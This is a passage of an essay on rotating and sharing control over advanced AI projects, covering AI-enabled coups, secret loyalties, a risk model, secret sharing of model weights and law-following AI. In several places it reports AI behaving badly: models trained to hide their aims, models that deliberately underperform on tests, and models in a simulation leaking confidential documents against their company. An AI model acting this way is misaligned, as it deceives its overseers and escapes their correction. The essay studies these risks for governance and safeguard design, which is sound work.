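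A ruler who relied on AI systems would also need them to stay loyal as they learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping many copies of the systems in different places, so that no local disaster could destroy them all. The regime could restore an unaltered copy whenever a hard decision came up, and have trusted systems inspect those that had been learning for longer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an AI system whose goal is to enforce a constitution. It would be as if Americans could "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

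A constitution of that kind could in principle protect rotation instead of ending it. Finnveden and colleagues note that people who distrust one another might jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise, which could solve some commitment problems. But they would have to do this before any of them became dominant, and they would have to prevent the first holder from changing the enforcing system's instructions.

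### How far the argument reaches

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime like this is possible, without claiming that it is likely. They assume that its builders have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also assume that the regime starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. They are more confident that the regime could store its values accurately, and that it could defeat its enemies, than that anyone could stop an AI system's goals from drifting. They also worry that a cyberattack might cause worldwide damage to a highly centralised regime.

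Within those limits, they are especially confident that a society willing to give up progress could last for millions of years on Earth. They think even a trillion years is more likely than not possible, provided that no alien civilisation interferes.

One objection is that nobody yet knows how to align AI systems this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the likely outcome without such alignment is rule by misaligned AI systems rather than a return to ordinary politics. In that case, a human successor would have nothing to take over.

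The assumption of dominance is easier to attack, because dominance is much of what a would-be permanent ruler would have to achieve. A reader of Forethought's summary asked what would happen if several long-lasting institutions had conflicting values. They might fight or compete, and a kind of natural selection could keep changing the world. Sceptics also doubt that any government could control how a culture's values develop, since none has so far. A world government without rivals might decay, as protected monopolies often do.

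These objections weaken the claim about millions of years more than the case for worrying about rotation. To end rotation, the first holder only has to be too strong to remove on the day of the first handover. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant group could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. A holder who kept power past the first handover date could start the same way.

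### Ruling with fewer supporters

To stay in control past the first handover, the holder would need to deal with everyone at home who might object, but would not need a world government or a cure for ageing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI could make this easier. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could replace them.

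Evo Morales gave up Bolivia's presidency after the army's commander turned against him, but a president with automated forces would have no commander who could do that.

Davidson and colleagues don't think armies will deliberately build machines for a dictator. In one of their scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority if the two conflict. The head of state can then give an illegal order that at least some of the robots will follow.

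An AI system might obey a particular person rather than whoever lawfully holds the office. This flaw could go unnoticed while that person is the office-holder, because the system would behave exactly as it should. A handover would expose the flaw, because the system would not start obeying the successor on the appointed day.

Someone could also build AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve a company or government while working for one individual. A chief executive who had replaced human researchers with obedient AI could tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would do the same to the next, until the loyalty reached systems that the army used. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, although in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered the existing examples basic and easy to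 discover.

A holder could end rotation without missing a handover if the AI systems were secretly loyal to them. The holder could leave on time, give the successor every password and still control the systems from outside. The Medici ruled Florence in much the same way, although Florentines knew who held power.

A third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Davidson and colleagues expect this to become more likely as development grows more expensive and companies hold back their most dangerous models. In 2026 Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, only to its own staff and selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. It wanted flaws repaired before attackers had similar tools. This was a sensible precaution, but it let one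 company decide which organisations could prepare.

These dangers reinforce one another. For example, exclusive access to the best AI would help a chief executive hide secret loyalties from auditors with weaker tools. A head of state could ask an AI adviser how to get loyal systems into the army and whether enough of them were in place.

### Doubts about AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. For loyal systems to carry out a coup from inside the state, its army or government would also have to use them widely. Davidson and colleagues don't assume that the country is already a dictatorship, that anyone has solved alignment, or that there will be only one leading AI company, though they think having only one would make a coup much more likely.

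Davidson and colleagues rely on reasoning and invented scenarios, because nobody has yet used AI in this way to take over a country. Armies test equipment carefully, and methods for detecting secret loyalties may improve as quickly as methods for hiding them. They accept both points but expect a war or an arms race to shorten the tests. They also think precautions such as independent audits could make the risk very low, even though a leader on the way to seizing power might remove some of them.

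A plotter might also lose control to the AI systems used in the plot. Someone who seizes power against the wishes of most people has to rely heavily on AI systems and has few humans to check them. If those systems have hidden goals, they may let the plotter win and then take over. This risk might deter a well-informed plotter, but it would not preserve rotation if the plotter went ahead.

An incumbent could misuse the warning by accusing the chosen successor of planning a coup and refusing to hand over control. The accusation might even be true. Leaders who fear a rival's coup may also put their own allies in charge of AI projects, which makes it easier for them to carry out a coup themselves.

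### Is one secure holder safer than many?

Losing rotation would be less alarming if a permanent holder were likely to rule well. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether this is likely, and about whether one holder would be more dangerous than many people with equally powerful AI.

The optimistic argument starts from why past rulers did harm. Many feared that they and their families would die if they lost power, so they attacked possible rivals. Others wanted wealth that they could get only by exploiting people, as when King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber. Some did terrible damage because subordinates told them what they wanted to hear. In the 1950s, for example, a Soviet regional official promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed afterwards.

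A ruler with unrivalled AI would have little to fear and more wealth than anyone could use, and their AI adviser could tell them the truth. Making everyone else rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing. On this view, a ruler who is slightly more kind than cruel would probably become better over time, and the main danger is that the ruler belongs to the small minority who enjoy other people's suffering. One defender of the argument puts the chance of such an extremely bad ruler at 1% to 10%, but admits this is a guess.

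Many holders, by contrast, might fear one another. If each had AI that could invent weapons or build even better AI, whoever struck first might win everything, and one reckless holder would be enough to start the fight.

The opposing argument also uses Leopold, who treated people worse where he was less accountable. He was a tolerable king to Belgians, who had some power over him, but was responsible for mass death among the Congolese, who had none. A ruler's wealth would also not necessarily protect people who were no longer useful. Settlers in the United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land.

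An honest AI adviser may not help either, because rulers choose their advisers and many prefer ones who agree with them. Opponents of a single holder also doubt that small groups with AI could threaten the whole world. AI would improve defences too, so one laboratory might use it to cure a disease that another had used it to create.

The Leopold comparison is better evidence than the prediction about kindness, because it concerns how a real person used power, while the optimists' prediction concerns power more secure than anyone has ever held. But it doesn't show that having many holders would be safe, since defenders would have to stop every catastrophic weapon. Both sides would prefer to avoid the choice, either by not building such AI or by building AI that follows broadly shared values instead of one person's orders.

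Rotation falls between the two arrangements because it has one holder at a time but many over the years. If the optimists are right, it combines the disadvantages of both, since each holder has reason to fear the end of the term and each handover could put a sadist in control. If their opponents are right, a term limit helps only when people can hold the incumbent to account before the term ends. Replacing Leopold later would not have protected his subjects in the Congo while he ruled.

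### Forty years in a four-year term

A term of office limits how much can change under one person only if the pace of change stays roughly constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. At that rate, a four-year term would contain forty years of progress at the earlier pace, and even a one-year term like those in Athens would contain ten.

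MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on how fast research effort grows. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate. In a simple model, a thousandfold increase over ten years would be enough for a century's progress. They raise this to ten thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment, and project that AI research effort would grow at least ten billionfold.

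The ten years begin soon after AI matches human researchers, not in 2025, and the forecast assumes that nobody agrees to slow AI down. Projecting such rapid growth for a whole decade is risky, so MacAskill's confidence is fairly modest. In the Forethought summary, he gives just over a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, will start within ten years.

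Progress would also be uneven. Software and mathematics can advance quickly because researchers don't have to wait for physical experiments, whereas drug trials and particle physics take longer. A holder trying to stay in power would therefore probably have better tools for hacking and surveillance before having better robot soldiers. Early in a term, the holder might threaten a company's computer systems more than a country's army.

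MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difference by imagining the past century at ten times its real speed. The United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

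If technology advanced ten times faster, human thought and official procedures would not speed up as much. For people trying to keep up, it would be like living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps partly because its rules required fifteen days' notice. At ten times the pace, a month's delay would cover what is now ten months of progress.

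Constitutional limits are much slower to change. Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment in March 1947, and enough states had ratified it by February 1951. If people took as long to close a gap they found in an AI term limit, the technology could advance by nearly forty years in the meantime.

To keep the progress within one term to four years' worth, a government would have to cut the term to about five months. A holder who needed a year to learn the job would then leave before learning it.

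Fast change also gives incumbents a reason to stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues note that if wars and political upheavals speed up along with technology, a ruler who only wants to survive a normal lifetime may need an unusually stable regime. So even a ruler with no ambition to rule forever might decide that leaving office is too dangerous.

### A model of twenty years

Each handover may bring in someone who means to keep power from the start, while a long tenure gives a holder time to appoint allies and adapt the systems to their own wishes. A model with invented numbers shows how these two dangers compare. Each new holder has a 5% chance of ending rotation soon after taking office. There is also a yearly chance, which starts at 1%. If *q* is the chance that a new holder brings, *s* the chance of getting through one term's yearly risks, and *n* the number of terms, then the chance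 that rotation survives all of them is

((1 − *q*) × *s*)ⁿ.

Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each year a person stays. In a four-year term, *s* is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.90. Multiplying by 0.95 gives an 86% chance that the first holder hands over. The chance that all five holders do so over twenty years is about 47%. If one person holds power for the whole twenty years, the chance of a handover at the end is about 10%.

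The table gives the chance that rotation is still possible after twenty years for different terms and three assumptions about the yearly risk.

| Length of term | Holders in 20 years | Risk rises with each holder's tenure | Risk stays at 1% a year | Risk rises every year, whoever is in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 29% | 29% | 4% |
| 2 years | 10 | 44% | 49% | 6% |
| 4 years | 5 | 47% | 63% | 8% |
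| 5 years | 4 | 44% | 67% | 8% |
| 10 years | 2 | 29% | 74% | 9% |
| 20 years | 1 | 10% | 78% | 10% |

When the danger grows with tenure, four-year terms do best among those in the table. One-year terms do no better than ten-year terms, because they bring in so many new people. When the yearly danger stays at 1%, rotation lowers the chance of a handover at the end from 78% with a single holder to 63% with five holders in a row. Rotation helps only if the danger grows with tenure quickly enough to outweigh the danger that new holders add.

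With these numbers, a slow rise in the yearly chance is enough to make five four-year terms safer than one twenty-year term. It has to rise by more than about an eighth of a percentage point a year, which would take it from 1% in a person's first year to about 3.4% in their twentieth. If it rises by a full point a year, a single long term is safer only if each new holder brings a risk of more than about 35%.

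The last column assumes that the danger comes from the technology, which keeps improving whoever is in office, so a handover doesn't return the yearly risk to 1%. Survival is then unlikely whatever the term length, and shorter terms make it even less likely. Advanced AI probably involves both kinds of danger. A successor can dismiss a predecessor's allies and may be able to remove biased instructions from the systems, but will also inherit more powerful tools for staying in office.

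The model treats each holder's risk as independent, which makes rotation look better than it should. One holder could build a surveillance system for honest reasons, and a later one could use it to stay in power. The model also leaves out the possibility that a good holder strengthens the courts or auditors and makes every later handover safer.

Faster progress changes the results more than any of these refinements. Suppose the danger depends on how much technology advances during a holder's tenure, and progress is ten times as fast. A two-year term is then as risky as the twenty-year term in the table, with about a 10% chance that the first handover takes place. Shortening the term to about five months would restore the 86% chance, but a decade would then need 25 terms, and the chance that all 25 holders would hand over is about 2%.

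## How could rotation be built, and is it better than sharing control?

A rotation scheme for advanced AI has to divide control before anyone takes office, because every later rule is useless if the first holder can refuse to leave. The scheme below is invented, and most of its numbers could reasonably be different. It assumes a single frontier developer, licensed by a government, whose founders no longer control the votes.

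| Post | Holders | Term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | 4 years | Decides which models to develop and proposes releases |
| Board member | 9 | 6 years | Approves or refuses training runs and releases |
| Custodian | 9 | 3 years | Helps to unlock the model weights once the board approves |

Anyone who leaves one of these posts must wait six years before taking any of them.

### Choosing the posts and the people

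The board and the custodians can rotate more easily than the director, whose projects may take years. Exempting directors from any limit would protect that work, but a permanent director would soon know far more than the people supervising the project. The project could instead divide the job between a head of research with no term limit, who would run the experiments, and a director with a four-year term, who would decide what to train and what to release. The board could dismiss either of them by a simple majority. If directors begin to sign whatever the head of research gives them, the person making the decisions will have no term limit.

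Board members could choose their own successors, as the trustees of Anthropic's trust do. That keeps politicians out, but it lets a group of friends keep choosing other friends. Having a president appoint the members gives voters some indirect say, but it also gives one politician a way to gain control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, looks to US nuclear regulators for a compromise. The president appoints the five members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Senate confirms them. At most three may come from one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. AI has no settled profession from which to draw such a list. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Whoever wrote the list would therefore have a lot of influence.

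In the invented project, the legislature fills three seats, allied governments fill three, and a lottery among people on the academy's list fills the other three. A simple majority of five therefore needs members from at least two of these sources. Irreversible steps need seven votes, and any two sources supply only six, so these steps need some support from all three. The warning signs from Florence are a list that keeps shrinking and new members who mostly used to work for the director.

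### Terms, intervals and the last day

Three of the nine board members leave every two years. If newcomers need a year to learn the job, six members know it in the first year after each change, and all nine know it in the second. Shorter terms would leave members less time to become friends with the staff they supervise, but newcomers would spend a larger share of each term learning. Board members leave in even-numbered years and directors in odd-numbered ones, so a new director always starts with an experienced board. Extending a director's term is the clearest evidence of trouble, because a board that twice decides the moment is too dangerous for a new director has in effect abolished the limit.

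The six-year waiting interval covers all three posts to avoid a weakness in Venice's system, where nobles could spend the interval in another powerful office. A lifetime ban would be stricter, but it would waste experience and give a departing director less reason to leave quietly. If the interval also barred people from working for rivals and suppliers, the project would have to pay them in the meantime, or only the rich could afford to serve. The interval has failed if former directors keep returning as consultants whose advice people are afraid to ignore.

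The project also needs a rule for what happens if a term ends before a successor is ready. Letting the incumbent stay avoids a gap, but it rewards incumbents who delay the succession, as it did Joseph Kabila in Congo. Opponents can also block a handover that requires a vote, as they did in Yugoslavia. Its collective presidency had eight members, who took turns chairing it for a year each. In May 1991 the chair was due to pass to Stjepan Mesić of Croatia, but the members had to vote to confirm him, and Serbia and its allies blocked him. The chair stayed empty for about six weeks, and by the time he took it, Croatia and Slovenia had declared independence and fighting had begun. The country was already breaking up, so the blocked handover was probably more a symptom than a cause.

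In the invented project, the director's authority ends on a fixed date that no vote can postpone, and a deputy takes over if necessary. Custodians, however, stay until their successors have working keys, because a missing custodian could leave the weights locked.

### Review on leaving

Athenians audited officials after they left office, which is too late for someone who may have planted a secret loyalty in an AI system, so the review here starts six months before the director leaves. Auditors whom the director did not choose read the records of who used the most capable models and what instructions they gave, and check for private agreements with suppliers. They could also use a method that Davidson and colleagues suggest in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which is to take a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and store it in several places. If a later fingerprint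 differs, someone has changed the weights.

A review with heavy penalties may deter abuse, or it may give a director a reason not to leave office, as with Caesar. The project could reduce that danger by punishing deliberate wrongdoing but not honest mistakes, and by making directors as open to prosecution during their term as after it, so that staying would not protect them. People should worry if every report is clean, or if one new director after another uses the review to ruin their predecessor.

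The last step is a yearly rehearsal to catch AI systems that are personally loyal to the director. The deputy runs the project for a week, during which the absent director gives the systems some harmless orders that they should refuse. A system with a well-hidden loyalty might pass, but the test would catch careless design.

### Passing on the keys

The project encrypts the weights with a secret number. It then uses a method called secret sharing to give each custodian a share of that number that is useless alone.

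In the simplest case, any two of three custodians can recover the secret, which in this example is the number 7. The project draws a line that meets the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can work out where it meets the axis. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one custodian alone learns nothing about the secret. If more than two custodians must agree, the project uses a curve instead of a line. Real secrets are also much larger numbers.

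When a custodian leaves, the project draws a new line through the same secret, 7, such as *y* = 7 + 5*x*, and hands out new points. Someone who combines the old point (1, 10) with the new point (2, 17) gets 3 instead of 7. But two people who both kept their old points could still find 7, so the project has to change the secret regularly, encrypt the weights again and destroy the old files.

Requiring more custodians to agree lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk of paralysis. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of nine custodians has a 5% chance of helping a thief and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed.

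| Custodians needed | Chance that a thief gets enough help | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | about 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 0.8% | about 1 in 330,000 |
| 6 | about 1 in 870,000 | 0.8% |
| 9 | about 1 in 500 billion | 61% |

Six looks like a sensible number, but the table assumes that custodians act independently. Nine custodians in one country might all give in to its government, so the project should spread them across several countries.

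Custodians guard only the stored file. While a model is running, its weights are in the memory of thousands of chips, and engineers' access to that memory needs its own limits. For example, access could expire every few months unless two colleagues renew it. Custodians serve no purpose if staff keep an unlocked copy because the official procedure is too slow.

### The internet's root key

Shared custody already protects the internet's domain names. Computers use digital signatures to check that a name such as example.org leads to the right address, and these signatures ultimately depend on one secret number, the root key. Someone who copied it could forge answers that computers would accept as genuine.

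ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant machines at two sites in the United States. At each site, seven volunteers called cryptographic officers hold the keys to safe deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the machines. At least three officers must attend each signing ceremony. According to *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, published by IANA, the ICANN service that manages the root, staff invite more than three in case flights are delayed, and a typical ceremony takes three to four hours. Seven other volunteers hold cards that can decrypt a backup after a disaster. Employees of ICANN and of Verisign, which helps run the root, can't volunteer.

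Anyone can watch the ceremonies online. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* records that the organisers replaced two officers at a ceremony in California in February 2025.

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* sets no fixed term for officers but lets IANA retire them after five years, starting with the longest-serving. IANA retires at most one officer per ceremony to preserve knowledge. A departing officer stays until a successor is ready, then attends a final ceremony to hand over the credentials. Volunteers who hold the backup cards have no term limit.

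In practice, people stayed much longer than five years. The dates in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* show that ten of the original fourteen officers served at least twelve years. Most turnover came after 2021, and one officer and three backup cardholders have served since 2010. Nobody is known to have stolen the key in that time. Shared custody seems to have worked well for over a decade with very little rotation.

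The organisers were also slow to replace the key itself. ICANN had planned to replace it every three years, but first did so in 2018, a year late, because many network operators had not updated their systems. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives a nominal life of five years, which the second key also exceeded. Its replacement appeared alongside it in January 2025 and took over on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned, though some systems were affected. ICANN is due to revoke the old key in January 2027, so computers will have had both keys for two years.

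The comparison with AI fails on revocation. A root key works only while other computers trust it, so an old copy becomes useless when they stop, but copied model weights still work for anyone with enough chips. The volunteers also have little to gain from refusing to attend or from plotting together, whereas AI custodians could face enormous bribes and threats.

### Terms that end at a capability threshold

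A four-year term could contain decades of technological change if AI speeds up research. One answer is to end a term when AI reaches a certain level of ability. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty, applies this idea to a whole system of government. The interim arrangements would have to be replaced by permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

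If a leader's term ends when AI reaches a set level of capability, that leader may control the evidence of whether it has. A director who must leave when AI matches human researchers has a reason to say it doesn't yet. Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had declared AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration. But experts need reliable tests, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

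Computing power is easier to measure than ability. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests every time "effective compute", which also counts better algorithms, doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. The invented project could end a director's term after four years or eight doublings, whichever came first. If compute doubled every six months, the two limits would coincide. If it doubled every month, the term would last only eight months, which is too short to learn the job.

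The threshold is better used to require a vote on renewing the director's authority. After eight doublings, the director loses the authority to start larger training runs unless seven board members renew it, and must still leave after four years. The threshold can therefore restrict a director's power early but never extend the term. If test results keep falling just below the threshold, someone outside the project should repeat the tests.

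Neither kind of deadline constrains a holder who is willing to wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. The government could deposit valuable assets with a third party, but if it got them back on a set date or once AI reached a set level, it could wait and then attack. The paper instead proposes leaving some assets there permanently, such as AI chips in a country the government doesn't control. The government could use the chips remotely but would lose them if it broke its word. By inference, a rotation scheme could put much of a project's computing power beyond its director's control in the same way.

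### AI that answers to an office

In December 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders when the president briefly imposed martial law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* uses their refusal as an example of a check on power that governments could lose by replacing people with obedient machines. AI systems might preserve this check if they obeyed an office under law, and obeyed its occupant only while that person lawfully held it.

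Davidson and colleagues make a similar recommendation. They want AI systems to follow only orders that fit the official purposes of the institution using them, and they want a company's systems to refuse to help executives escape the board's supervision.

Legal scholars disagree about how much loyalty an AI system owes its user. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when these serve the people they work for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) accepts that limit but otherwise puts the user's benefit above all else. Such an agent might help a director find every legal way to delay leaving. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes agents that accept the law from an "internal point of view". They would obey without the threat of punishment and might also respect a law's purpose, which in this case is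 to make the director leave.

Existing technology could enforce part of a rotation. Every order could require a digital signature that belongs to the office and expires at midnight on the last day of the term. Patell and Guest mention a precedent, the locks that stop individuals from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation, though these don't restrain the military as a whole. An expired signature would keep a former director out of the project's systems, but it would not disable a stolen copy of the AI or a secret instruction that a model had already accepted.

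For the AI itself to protect a handover, all of the following would have to be true:

- It can identify the lawful office-holder, even when two people claim the post or someone feeds it false news.
- It refuses unlawful orders that a clever holder has disguised or broken into innocent-looking pieces.
- Nobody can retrain it secretly, although the board can still correct its faults.
- Any AI system that it helps to build has the same properties.
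- Outsiders can check all this without relying on the holder.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some hope for checking a model for hidden aims, but little for the rest. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it. The fourth failed because it could talk to the model but could not examine its weights or training data. Auditors would therefore need full access, which a dishonest director would try to deny them.

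In a simulation by Anthropic, a fictional company adopted new aims that conflicted with the goal it had earlier given its AI model. Models from several developers sometimes leaked confidential documents to an outsider who shared the old goal. The scenario was contrived, and developers have since replaced those models, but a new director could face the same behaviour from AI systems that a predecessor had instructed.

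The evidence on secret retraining is more discouraging. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. They also expect it to be extremely hard to make a rule persist while AI systems build their own successors. A method that achieved this could also lock in a bad rule.

The law may also be unclear or captured. Davidson and colleagues consider letting a committee interpret it for AI systems, but a committee that every system obeyed could itself stage a coup. A law-following system would presumably have accepted the ruling that let Nayib Bukele run again in El Salvador, since the judges held office under the law. For now, AI that answers to an office is worth having as one of several safeguards but is too unreliable to replace the human ones.

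### What the existing proposals share out

The main published proposals divide control among several parties at once instead of passing it from one to the next. Davidson and colleagues want frontier developers to have strong independent boards, and employees to keep their influence even after AI could replace them. Contracts would let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects. AI from several developers would help design military systems, and nobody would command enough of those systems to seize power.

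They would share access according to how dangerous each use of AI is. The public could use AI for strategic advice wherever possible, so that no leader had a monopoly on it. Powerful hacking tools would go first to people who defend critical systems, and several government bodies would supervise weapons research.

Forethought's plan for an international project is more centralised. It would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The other founders would have 15% of the votes between them, so all nine together would have 67%, just over the threshold. The project would encrypt the weights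 and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres.

Neither proposal limits how long any individual may hold a post. Forethought's deadline applies to the arrangement as a whole, and each government could keep the same delegate throughout. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for a temporary arrangement because people could design a better permanent one later, with AI's help. Its model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964. Permanent agreements replaced them in 1973, and the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes. But AGI might make the United States strong enough to ignore its partners, which satellites never did.

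The two proposals also differ on how many developers there should be. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless other dangers made it necessary. In the international plan, at least a short monopoly is an advantage, because a project without close rivals can slow down without being overtaken.

### Rotation and sharing compared

Sharing control does more than rotation to prevent the worst outcomes, because it restrains the first holder from the first day, while a term limit does nothing until the term ends. The two are closer on other measures.

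A single director can decide quickly, and rotation slows the project only around each handover, whereas requiring several approvers slows every decision. That delay is easier to accept if stopping work is easier than starting it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting any staff member pause a training run, with senior approval for pauses longer than an hour, and requiring more votes for irreversible steps than for reversible ones. This arrangement works less well when delay is dangerous, for instance during an attack when only a restricted model can find the flaw. The board could approve some emergency uses in advance and have each permission expire after a week.

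Rotation slowly weakens security because more and more people learn how the system works. Nine custodians with three-year terms add up to 36 people over twelve years. By contrast, dividing a secret among people who serve at the same time makes it harder to steal. Wide public access is the least secure way to share, and it lets people use a model without giving them any say over how its developer trains the next one.

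Deadlock is mainly a problem of sharing control, and rotating the chair achieves little if the same members keep the power to block decisions. The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates every month, but the five permanent members can always veto a resolution. Russia held the presidency when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The next day it vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion, using a veto it has whether or not it holds the presidency.

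Rotation is more useful against collusion. Nine approvers who work together for twenty years may come to protect one another, and a director has time to learn what each of them wants. Regular turnover breaks up such groups and brings in people who owe the existing members nothing. But successive directors can also collude, each sparing a predecessor's allies in the hope that the next director will do the same. Someone outside the line of succession therefore has to do the review.

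Neither rotation nor shared control makes nine people the equals of everyone else. Sharing control leaves each holder with less arbitrary power, and when several developers compete, users can switch between them, which is one of Kolodny's tempering factors. But sharing can also entrench a hierarchy. Forethought concedes that its founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, and under its plan the United States would keep its majority until the members agreed on another arrangement. Rotation could weaken that hierarchy a little if, for example, countries outside the founding group took turns filling some seats.

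Switzerland has combined rotation with shared control since 1848. The seven members of its Federal Council govern together, and each runs a department. Each year, parliament elects one of them president, and it may not choose the same person twice in a row. The president leads the meetings but can't command the other six, so a bad president can do only limited damage, and no president would gain much by refusing to step down. Council members have no term limit, however, and many serve for about a decade. An AI project could copy the shared executive and add a term limit, provided its members could act quickly enough in an emergency.
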